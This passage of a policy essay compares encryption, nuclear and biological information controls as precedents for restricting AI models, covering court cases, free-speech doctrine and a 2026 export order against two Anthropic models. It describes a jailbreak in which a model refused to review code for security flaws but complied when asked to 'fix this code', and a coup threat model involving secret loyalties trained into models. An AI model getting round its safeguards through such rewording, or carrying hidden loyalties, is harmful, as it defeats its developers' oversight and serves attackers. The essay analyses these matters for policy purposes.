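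Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wanted to show how easily a programmer could build encryption from a hash function. The code he submitted left the hash function out, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court ruled for him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she thought it made little or no sense to exempt printed material while restricting the same material in electronic form. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one, on somewhat narrower grounds. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning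 a government bar on speech before anyone publishes it. The majority made three findings against the scheme:

1. It required a licence before publication and so burdened scientific expression. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.
2. It gave officials unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules offered no more specific guidance.
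3. It lacked procedural safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer an application to the President, but the President had no deadline, and a disappointed applicant could not go to court.

The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. The majority replied that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. They also thought the government's argument went too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that shouldn't give the government power to censor speech.

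The ruling was much narrower than the slogan "code is speech". The judges wrote that much software surely isn't expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. The government hadn't argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so they didn't decide whether such a danger would have justified the restriction. One of the two judges in the majority also saw some merit in the dissenting judge's view that exporting encryption code mostly meant supplying a tool. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) concluded that the decision essentially represented the views of a single judge.

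The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government announced looser rules before the rehearing could take place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but he lost in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he couldn't show the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue (IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it binds no court, though a judge could still find its reasoning persuasive.

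### Junger and Karn

Peter Junger's case is less famous but probably the better precedent. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a chapter of his textbook on paper but told him an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that opinion has not been withdrawn. But the judges gave the government more room to regulate code than the Ninth Circuit had. They said courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but because the rules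 had just changed, they sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did for encryption.

Philip Karn had less success in court. The State Department let him export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints source code, but not a disk containing such code. In March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. After the President moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Karn was right. Camp's *Code as Speech* describes the courts as split over the three cases. The Supreme Court never heard any of them.

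### Whether weights are speech

Model weights resemble object code more than source code, because nobody can read them to learn what the developer thinks. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues from this difference that there is no general right to publish weights. Similarly, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment is likely to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, although the publisher presents the paper as a starting point for further work.

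Others think language models deserve more protection. An article in Lawfare argues that they are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to be "pure speech", which would require courts to apply their strictest test, though it concedes that this is contestable. A printing press also exists to produce expression but isn't itself speech, although a law against presses would still burden speech.

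The answers a model gives might have more First Amendment protection than its weights. Barthold (2026) gives two reasons in *AI + 1A*: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. The right to receive information would matter especially for open-weight models from China, because it belongs to the American user and doesn't depend on the developer having any rights.

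Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. A chatbot can name its favourite Beatle even if nobody at the company shares the opinion, so it is hard to say which person is speaking. Salib makes much the same argument but accepts that the First Amendment limits rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, though less strictly than it limits rules on speech itself. Salib's position seems the most convincing of these. It avoids treating a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, as an essay, but would still require the government to give good reasons for taking them away.

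Vagle, writing in October 2026, thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but wants his proposed protections in any licensing scheme. That is prudent because a scheme with those protections could survive if a court later ruled that weights are speech. Judging by Bernstein, the scheme would need specific published grounds for refusal, a firm deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. The government might also have to go to court and prove its case, though the Ninth Circuit left that point open.

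Under current export law, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a single company, without first inviting public comment, as Lawfare explains. Such an order would be vulnerable if a court decided that it restricted speech. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export at all. The essay adds that the export rules exempt widely published software, broadly to protect free access to information. This exemption would fit a model whose weights are already public better than one that Anthropic keeps on its own servers.

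Someone still has to bring a legal challenge to AI controls. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking in June 2026 who outside the AI companies would have standing. The companies have reasons to keep quiet. In the 1990s, software firms told the National Research Council that they avoided criticising the export rules because they were at the mercy of the officials who ran them. AI developers that need government approval for their next model are in a similar position.

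### What proof a court would demand

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test that American courts normally apply to limits on speech. The government must show that its rule serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored, and is the least restrictive way to achieve its end. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about the evidence and whether less restrictive alternatives exist.

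A ban on publication requires even stronger proof. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices who ruled against it wrote that, to justify a ban, publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government has occasionally persuaded a judge to stop publication, most famously in United States v. Progressive, over an article about the hydrogen bomb.

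The Pentagon Papers standard requires the government to prove that publication would "surely" cause "immediate" harm, and a higher death toll doesn't help prove either. A control that cuts the yearly chance of an attack killing 10 million people by 1 in 10,000 might easily pass a cost-benefit test. But a lawyer who told a judge that publication had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster would lose. The harm wouldn't be immediate either, since someone would need months to turn a model's advice into a virus.

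Irreparable harm is easier to prove, because nobody can recall published weights. A court might therefore relax the immediacy requirement, reasoning that an order would be useless if it came only once the danger was imminent. No appeals court seems to have considered this question for an AI model.

The Sixth Circuit's milder test would still be demanding. The government could show that the harm from hacking is real by citing break-ins that criminals and spies have carried out with AI. It would have much less evidence for biology, because the strongest results there come from questions and written plans, not laboratory work.

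The government would also have to show that its rule reduced the harm. If an equally capable Chinese model were already available for download, banning the publication of an American one would hardly reduce the danger, so the practical argument about copying would also be a constitutional argument against the ban.

A persuasive case might include a laboratory trial in which people succeeded with this model and failed without it. The government would also need evidence that no comparable model was available and that filtering the training data hadn't removed the danger. Collecting all this would probably take months, but courts want any restraint before publication to be brief. Officials could avoid some of the delay by testing models before their developers were ready to publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests staged drug approval as one template, but that process usually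 takes years, so officials would have to adapt it a good deal.

A court ruling that protected the publication of model weights might not secure open access for long. The government could still restrict the chips needed to train the next model, and it is much harder to argue that a chip is speech.

### Concentrated power

Encryption protects people from whoever controls the network but gives them no power over others. A very capable AI model could give its owner a great deal of that power, so a rule about who may have one can also affect who governs.

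Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or to keep it, has always needed soldiers and officials to go along, and sometimes enough of them refuse. Davidson and his co-authors think that AI could eventually do so much of the work that a small group would no longer need their consent. They are concerned about three developments:

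- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to models far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Controls meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists could easily help concentrate power. In June 2026, before fully lifting its order against Anthropic, the US government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. The government may have had good security reasons for this. But choosing which institutions get access also lets a government exclude its opponents, and some critics already suspected that the original order was a reprisal.

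Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI, so the scenario is speculative. But governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, far more people than terrorists did. Anyone who supports controls because of the small chance of an AI-assisted pandemic should also weigh the small chance of an AI-assisted dictatorship.

Business arguments for open weights sometimes sound like warnings about concentrated political power. They are reasonable, but the harms they involve, such as overpriced chatbots, are much smaller than a coup. The letter published by Microsoft (2026) praises open weights for encouraging competition and giving Americans more control over technology they depend on. A newsletter post by Farahany passes on the suspicion that some calls for regulation protect profitable companies more than the public.

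Publishing a model's weights disperses power less than it seems to, because people also need chips to run the model. If a government has a million suitable chips and a group of citizens has ten, both can run the same model, but the government can get 100,000 times as much work out of it. Open weights would still help if the alternative were a secret model years ahead of the rest, because they narrow the gap in quality between the best private model and what everyone else can use.

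Open weights can also help people who want to dominate others. A military government that couldn't train its own model could download one and use it to read citizens' messages or look for dissidents, and no supplier could cut it off. Davidson and his co-authors recommend, among other precautions, training models to refuse to help with a coup and letting outsiders check them for secret loyalties. Open weights would make the checks easier, but anyone who downloaded the model could train the refusals out.

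They also recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has sole access. A company could do this without publishing the weights, by offering the same hosted model to the legislature, the courts, opposition parties and the public. But a single order can end this arrangement, as Anthropic's customers discovered, and an aspiring dictator would have every reason to give one. A law could guarantee access on equal terms and place copies of the weights with several independent bodies. Those bodies would have to be more independent than Clipper's two custodians, which were both agencies of the same executive branch.

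### When the feared harm is larger

The privacy objection weakens as the feared harm grows. Most people would accept having their questions stored for a month, and an occasional mistaken refusal, if this clearly made a pandemic less likely. They would have less reason to accept this if attackers could avoid the controls by downloading another model.

A larger harm does less to weaken the speech objection, at least in an American court. Preventing 100 deaths is already a compelling interest, and even if 10 million lives were at stake, the government would still have to prove that publication would cause the deaths. Better evidence that a particular model enables attacks would weaken the objection more than a higher projected death toll would.

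The objection about concentrated power usually gets stronger as models get more dangerous, because a dangerous model is likely to be useful to a repressive government too. Biology is a partial exception. Knowing how to make a virus spread more easily doesn't help a government much in running a country, and a government that wants this knowledge can hire virologists. A rule that kept only that knowledge from the public would shift very little power. Hacking is different, because a secret police force would want to break into any phone or network. Restricting the best hacking models to the government and its chosen companies would therefore be much more dangerous than restricting help with pandemic viruses.

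## Nuclear and biological information controls as alternative precedents

If AI differs from encryption in the number of people its misuse could kill, the rules on weapons knowledge may be a better precedent than the crypto wars. Governments have tried to stop people from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works and how to make a deadly flu virus spread through the air. A judge and a panel of scientists backed limits on publication because the danger was so great, but both secrets were published within months. Nuclear controls have lasted mainly because a bomb needs materials that are very hard to get.

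### Restricted Data

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons, the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, but the real Szilard had more success. In February 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, he began asking physicists in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French team. But by June 1940, without prompting from the government, a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before journals published them.

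One of the papers they held back showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists also measured graphite, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This may be the best example of scientific secrecy hindering a weapon, though Germany's project had plenty of other problems. The secrecy depended on a few physicists, most of whom agreed about the danger, and it only had to last a few years.

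Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have restricted technical information and left basic science free. Nobody could find a good dividing line, so the final Act covered nearly everything about atomic energy and called it Restricted Data. Under the current definition, from 1954, this means all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
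- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Information that fits the definition is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision, even if that person has never worked for the government. Quist points out that a private researcher could be barred from possessing information they had worked out themselves. The wording would seem to cover a bomb design that an AI model produced for someone at home.

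The government has seldom had to enforce its controls on nuclear information in court, because people have usually done as it asked. In 1950 Scientific American cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Since 1998 only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary has been able to classify private work, and they must do it personally and in writing. They first did so in 2001, for a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

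The United States began to rely less on secrecy fairly early. The 1954 law let officials declassify anything that posed no "undue risk" and let the country share reactor technology with foreign governments that accepted safeguards against military use.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The government's best-known lawsuit over Restricted Data targeted The Progressive, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 the magazine commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that the secrecy did little for the country's safety and kept the public out of the debate. Morland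 later described the article as "essentially an anti-nuclear diatribe".

In February 1979 the editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March.

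Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He believed it was the first such order against a publication in American history. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he couldn't find in public sources. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. The magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren replied that time can matter a great deal with such weapons, and that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

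Judge Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, unlike a mistake that "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Cass Sunstein's case for paying to keep an option open rests on the same idea. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Warren did not estimate how likely annihilation was or how much an injunction would reduce the chance. Without those estimates, his argument would justify suppressing almost anything that might help a country build a bomb.

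Warren also found that publication would do "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which met the test that two Supreme Court justices had set in the Pentagon Papers case. It is hard to call that damage immediate, since a country that read the article would still need years to build a bomb and might never use it. The ruling suggests that a judge who fears a big enough disaster may relax the requirement that harm be immediate. A government defending an AI control would want to cite the ruling, but it is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right. He also relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, though he wrote that he would have granted the injunction without the Act.

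The secret didn't last long. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 government report on bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. In June Warren ruled that the mistake hadn't made the report public. Then Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own bomb design in a letter to a senator and gave copies to newspapers. The government got a court order to stop The Daily Californian, Berkeley's student newspaper, from printing the letter, but the Madison Press Connection printed it on 16 September.

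The government dropped its cases against The Progressive and the student newspaper the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine had spent $150,000 on lawyers by then. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that an appeals court vacated the injunction. Morland's article appeared in November.

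The lawsuit may have helped to spread the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court papers had confirmed Morland's design was broadly correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. An order against an AI model could have a similar effect, because attackers would learn from it which model was worth stealing.

The article does not seem to have led to a wave of new hydrogen bombs. Since 1979 only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and many experts doubt India's claim. The probable reason is that, as Warren himself had written, a country needs a large industry as well as the idea.

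### Select agents and the bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged both sides in the Progressive case to settle. It warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, and a case of this kind arose in 2011.

American law already controlled dangerous organisms. Under the select-agent rules, which Congress tightened after the 2001 anthrax letters, the government keeps a list of several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory must register before it can hold or transfer anything on the list and keep it secure once it has it. The FBI checks the people who will have access. The rules cover the organisms and some of their genetic material, but scientists remain free to publish what they learn.

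The 2011 dispute was about H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. That is a death rate of 59 per cent, but the true rate could be much lower because people with mild infections may never have been tested. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

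Fouchier submitted his results to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had withheld publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board concluded that publishing the details needed to repeat the experiments would do more harm than good. In December it voted unanimously that the journals should leave them out, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. Authorised researchers would still get the full papers.

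The board could only advise, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that it had no legal power over the journals. In January, about 40 flu researchers voluntarily agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They saw no quick way to set up a system that would give the missing details only to people who needed them. On 30 March, after reading revised versions, the board changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Fouchier had also explained that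 his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air.

Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that the White House issued a policy on this kind of dual-use research the day before the vote. The policy required government agencies to look for dual-use risks in the work they fund, so that debate could start before anyone had written a paper.

The Dutch government had more power than the American board. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European rules control technology that could help someone make biological weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and Science published the paper in June. His employer went to court anyway, because the rules exempt basic research. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that he had needed the licence, since the work had a practical aim and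 the paper went beyond what was already public. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 because the scientists already had their licence and had nothing left to gain from the case. It did not decide whether Fouchier had needed the licence.

So one government lacked the power to stop publication, and the other had it but gave permission. The board reversed its position partly because of better evidence, which is how a review should work. But the failure to find a way to share the details with trusted people also mattered. AI developers are better placed to do this, because a company that hosts a model can let a vetted virologist ask it questions without handing over the weights, whereas a scientist who receives a confidential paper can forward it to anyone.

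### Export rules and safety tests

American export rules also cover some biological information, such as unpublished methods for producing the 1918 flu virus or the poison ricin. Bloomfield and colleagues warn about how these rules affect the testing of AI models. Developers ask biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and many of the best biologists are foreign. Showing one of them a prompt that contains controlled information can count as a deemed export, even in an American office. The exemption for published research doesn't cover a company's confidential test results, and it doesn't clearly cover a model's new combinations of public facts.

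A licence can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may leave out foreign experts, test less or risk breaking the law. The Commerce Department's rules are fairly flexible, because they let much of this information go to nationals of 43 mostly allied countries without a licence. The State Department's rules on military agents are much stricter. Even American testers have reason to worry, because the law forbids them to assist a biological weapons project anywhere, and it isn't entirely clear whether they may coax a model into describing a weapon as part of a safety test.

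OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The complaint is decent evidence that the rules cause delay. But Bloomfield and colleagues don't cite a case in which a tester missed a danger because of the rules, so their claim that the rules may be increasing the risk is plausible but unproven. They also accept that the rules encourage testing, because a developer could be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners. They propose a narrow exemption for approved testers, which would have little downside and keep the other controls in place.

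### Why nuclear controls lasted

In the 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight that might acquire them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Only ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons, though dozens could have made or acquired them.

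The limited spread of nuclear weapons was not mostly due to secrecy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. Vermeer points out that a nuclear secret could not be recovered once lost, and that a country with enough scientists could reach the same results without stealing anything. Governments therefore focused mainly on things they could monitor, such as uranium, plutonium, test explosions and missiles.

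The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls this work extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and says it has helped to reverse most violations, except North Korea's. The paper counted Iran as a success "thus far". Two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so inspections were not enough for those governments.

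Besides the scarcity of fissile material, three conditions helped nuclear controls work. Governments built the first bombs and employed nearly everyone who knew how. Hardly anybody needed a bomb design for ordinary business. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and worked together on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the 1990s, none of these three conditions still held for encryption, which had never depended on a scarce material.

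A rough calculation with made-up figures shows why the scarcity of materials mattered so much. Suppose 50 groups want a weapon, 1 in 10 can work out the design, and 1 in 100 can get the materials. If design skill and access to materials are unrelated, the expected number of groups that could build the weapon is 0.05 (50 × 0.1 × 0.01). Publishing the design to everyone raises that to 0.5. But if half of the groups could get the materials, publication would raise the number from 2.5 to 25. The nuclear leak of 1979 probably resembled the first case. A leak about biological weapons could be closer to the second, because the materials are easier to find.

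### RAND's comparison

Vermeer, in his study for RAND, compares four technologies on the features he considers most important for controlling them:

| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
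| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these precedents, only encryption carried a security risk and offered governments nothing physical to control. Vermeer therefore warns against basing AI controls on those used for encryption. He thinks policymakers should be wary of any rule that depends heavily on stopping the distribution of software or model weights.

He would borrow from the nuclear model only if AI posed a serious risk that everyone recognised, was expensive to acquire, and ran on hardware that governments could track. If dangerous AI became cheap, he would look to genetic engineering instead. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on safety rules that researchers widely followed.

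The table's least convincing entry is that genetic engineering has no military use. Vermeer explains that he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar and treating biological weapons separately, but the bird flu papers show how hard it is to separate the two. Asilomar is also a less reassuring precedent because a Soviet delegation joined the consensus while its government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. An AI developer might keep dangerous weights private because of professional norms, but those norms won't restrain a terrorist who already has the weights.

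Other critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already move them and China may learn to make its own. The article also argues that even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. That is a good point about rivalry between states but a weaker one about misuse, because a small improvement in a model could finally let a group make a working pathogen.

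Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that inspectors can tell civilian and military nuclear work apart. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. No similar line separates a model that helps design a medicine from one that helps design a nerve agent. They also note that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. They think that governments could control who gets enough chips to train the most advanced models, but that stopping the models from spreading afterwards would be nearly impossible.

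### How AI measures up

The critics mostly discuss AI in general, but small specialist models trained on protein or gene sequences meet some of the conditions better than chatbots do.

| Condition | General AI models | Specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Needed to train the best models, but not to copy them | Not needed for the model, though making a virus takes a laboratory |
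| Few legitimate users | No | Mostly yes |
| Government origin | No | Partly, through research grants |
| Broad agreement on the danger | No | More than for general models |

General AI models are hard to control mainly because they have so many legitimate users. The same model that might help a terrorist also writes software and answers customers' questions for ordinary businesses. The main advantage for regulators is that training the best models takes a huge number of chips, so governments have only a few companies to watch until somebody publishes the weights.

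Specialised models, by contrast, mostly serve researchers at institutions that a supplier could check. Many of their developers depend on public money, which gives governments some influence before a project starts. Even people who favour open access often make an exception for help with pandemic viruses. But these models take so little compute to train that chip controls would miss them, and a little fine-tuning can undo the filtering of their training data.

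For biology, the closest equivalent to uranium may be the physical ingredients, especially synthetic DNA and samples of dangerous viruses. The select-agent rules already cover many of these samples without requiring secrecy. New laboratory data on what makes viruses more dangerous might be another good target for controls. Few people have such data, governments fund much of it, and AI developers can't train on it until somebody shares it. Controlling it would still restrict science and wouldn't affect the sequences already in public databases.

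Neither kind of model has all the advantages that made nuclear controls last. A leaked model could also be more useful than Morland's article, because someone who downloads a capable AI model can ask it follow-up questions. A government that read the article in 1979 still needed scientists who could work out everything it left out.

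## Secret evidence and trust in security claims

A government that restricts dangerous knowledge may also keep its reasons secret, because revealing them can be dangerous too. The public must then decide how much to trust officials who can't or won't show their evidence. US officials asked for this trust in the 1990s, over encryption, and again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in an unpublished letter. Secrecy is easier to justify for biological weapons than it was in either case.

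### The classified facts about encryption

Officials in the 1990s sometimes told critics of the export controls that seeing the classified facts would change their minds. Critics found this hard to answer because they needed a clearance to check the facts, and anyone with a clearance couldn't discuss them.

The National Research Council's 1996 study tested the claim, since most of the panel's members had clearances and received secret briefings. The panel concluded that the debate over encryption policy "can be carried out in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". It accepted that many details had to stay secret and mattered to particular operations. But it did not think they were central to either side's arguments, or that people needed them to understand why the policy existed and how it should change.

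This makes sense, because most of the disputed facts were already public. Anyone could find out what foreign companies sold, what banks needed and how quickly a computer could break a 40-bit key. A secret file about a bombing that the NSA had prevented would have shown that interception was useful, which hardly anyone denied, but not that export controls could keep interception possible or how much harm the controls would do.

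The finding has limits. The cleared members saw what the agencies chose to show them. They were also judging a broad policy, and a decision about one product might depend much more on a secret detail.

### The FBI's locked phones

The public sometimes can't check evidence even when it isn't classified. In 2017 and early 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, argued for access to encrypted phones by citing how many the bureau had legal authority to search but couldn't open. The figure for the 2017 fiscal year was 7,775. In May 2018 the FBI admitted to the Washington Post that this was far too high. The newspaper reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and that an internal estimate put it at about 1,200.

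The bureau had counted some phones more than once across three databases, which it blamed on programming errors. The mistake was probably honest, but it made the problem look about six times as large as it was, and nobody outside the FBI had the records needed to catch it. Even 1,200 locked phones could obstruct many investigations, so the correction weakened the FBI's argument without refuting it.

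### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

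On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models worldwide.

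Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a type the Commerce Department often sends privately to chip companies that sell to China. The public did not see this one until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so at first even specialists had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but described a power over work on weapons of mass destruction.

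Lutnick relied on two other provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain what those services might do with the models, or why a rule about a few countries justified cutting off access for people from all other countries.

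The order's legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau concluded that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have that power.

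### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had a lot to lose from the order, and its account needs checking. On the day of the shutdown, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In its view, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

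The main outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the research paper privately, and she described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had collected open-source code with known flaws and written new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

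Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work and that blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software. She said in an interview in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

Other accounts are somewhat more favourable to the government. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same trick to look for flaws. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the company was mainly worried about "proofs of concept", short programs that show how a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic did not mention any such program in its first statement, but on 30 June it confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)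 that the model had written one.

This may be what Moussouris called a test script. A programmer often has to try the attack to check that a fix works.

Anthropic also reported that it gave the task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and that all of them produced the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it named the models, so anyone with the research paper could repeat the test.

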